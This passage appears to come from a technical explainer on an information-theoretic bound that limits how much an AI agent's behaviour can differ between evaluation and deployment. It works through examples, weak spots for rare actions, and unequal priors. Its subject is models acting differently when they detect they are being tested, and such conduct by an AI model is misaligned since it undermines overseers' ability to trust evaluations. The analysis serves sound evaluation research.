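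Suppose the only relevant observation is a feature that occurs in 60% of evaluation inputs and 40% of deployment inputs. It carries 0.0201 nats about the setting, so the information bound limits the TV between actions to 0.201. Applying data processing directly to TV gives a limit of 0.2, the TV between the observations. This direct limit is never worse than the information bound, which becomes vacuous at 0.5 nats, but information is easier to add up across observations. If 1,000 observations are independent given the setting and carry 0.0005 nats each, together they carry at most 0.5 nats.

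The formula requires equal weights for the two settings. If 99% of interactions took place in deployment, even observations that always revealed the setting would carry only 0.056 nats of information about it. The formula would then give 0.33, although the true TV could be 1.

Santos-Grueiro notes that the bound is neither sufficient nor necessary for verifying that a model is aligned, i.e. that it follows its intended objectives in general. A model with a 30% error rate in both settings can have a TV of 0, so behaving similarly in both doesn't show that a model behaves well. A model can also act identically in both settings even if its observations identify the setting perfectly, because the bound is only an upper limit.

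The bound is also weak for rare actions. A TV distance of 0.1 allows an action that never occurs in evaluation to occur in 10% of deployment cases. For the bound to limit this increase to one in 10,000, the observations could carry at most 0.000000005 nats of information about whether the agent is in evaluation or deployment. Confirming this would require an upper limit on the information in real deployment observations, but a classifier trained to tell the settings apart gives only a lower limit.

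The same action can have different consequences in testing and deployment. Deleting a file may be harmless in a test copy but damaging in a live system. If the agent's observations are the same in both settings, the bound on the change in its behaviour is zero, but the risk can still rise because the loss depends on something outside the observations.
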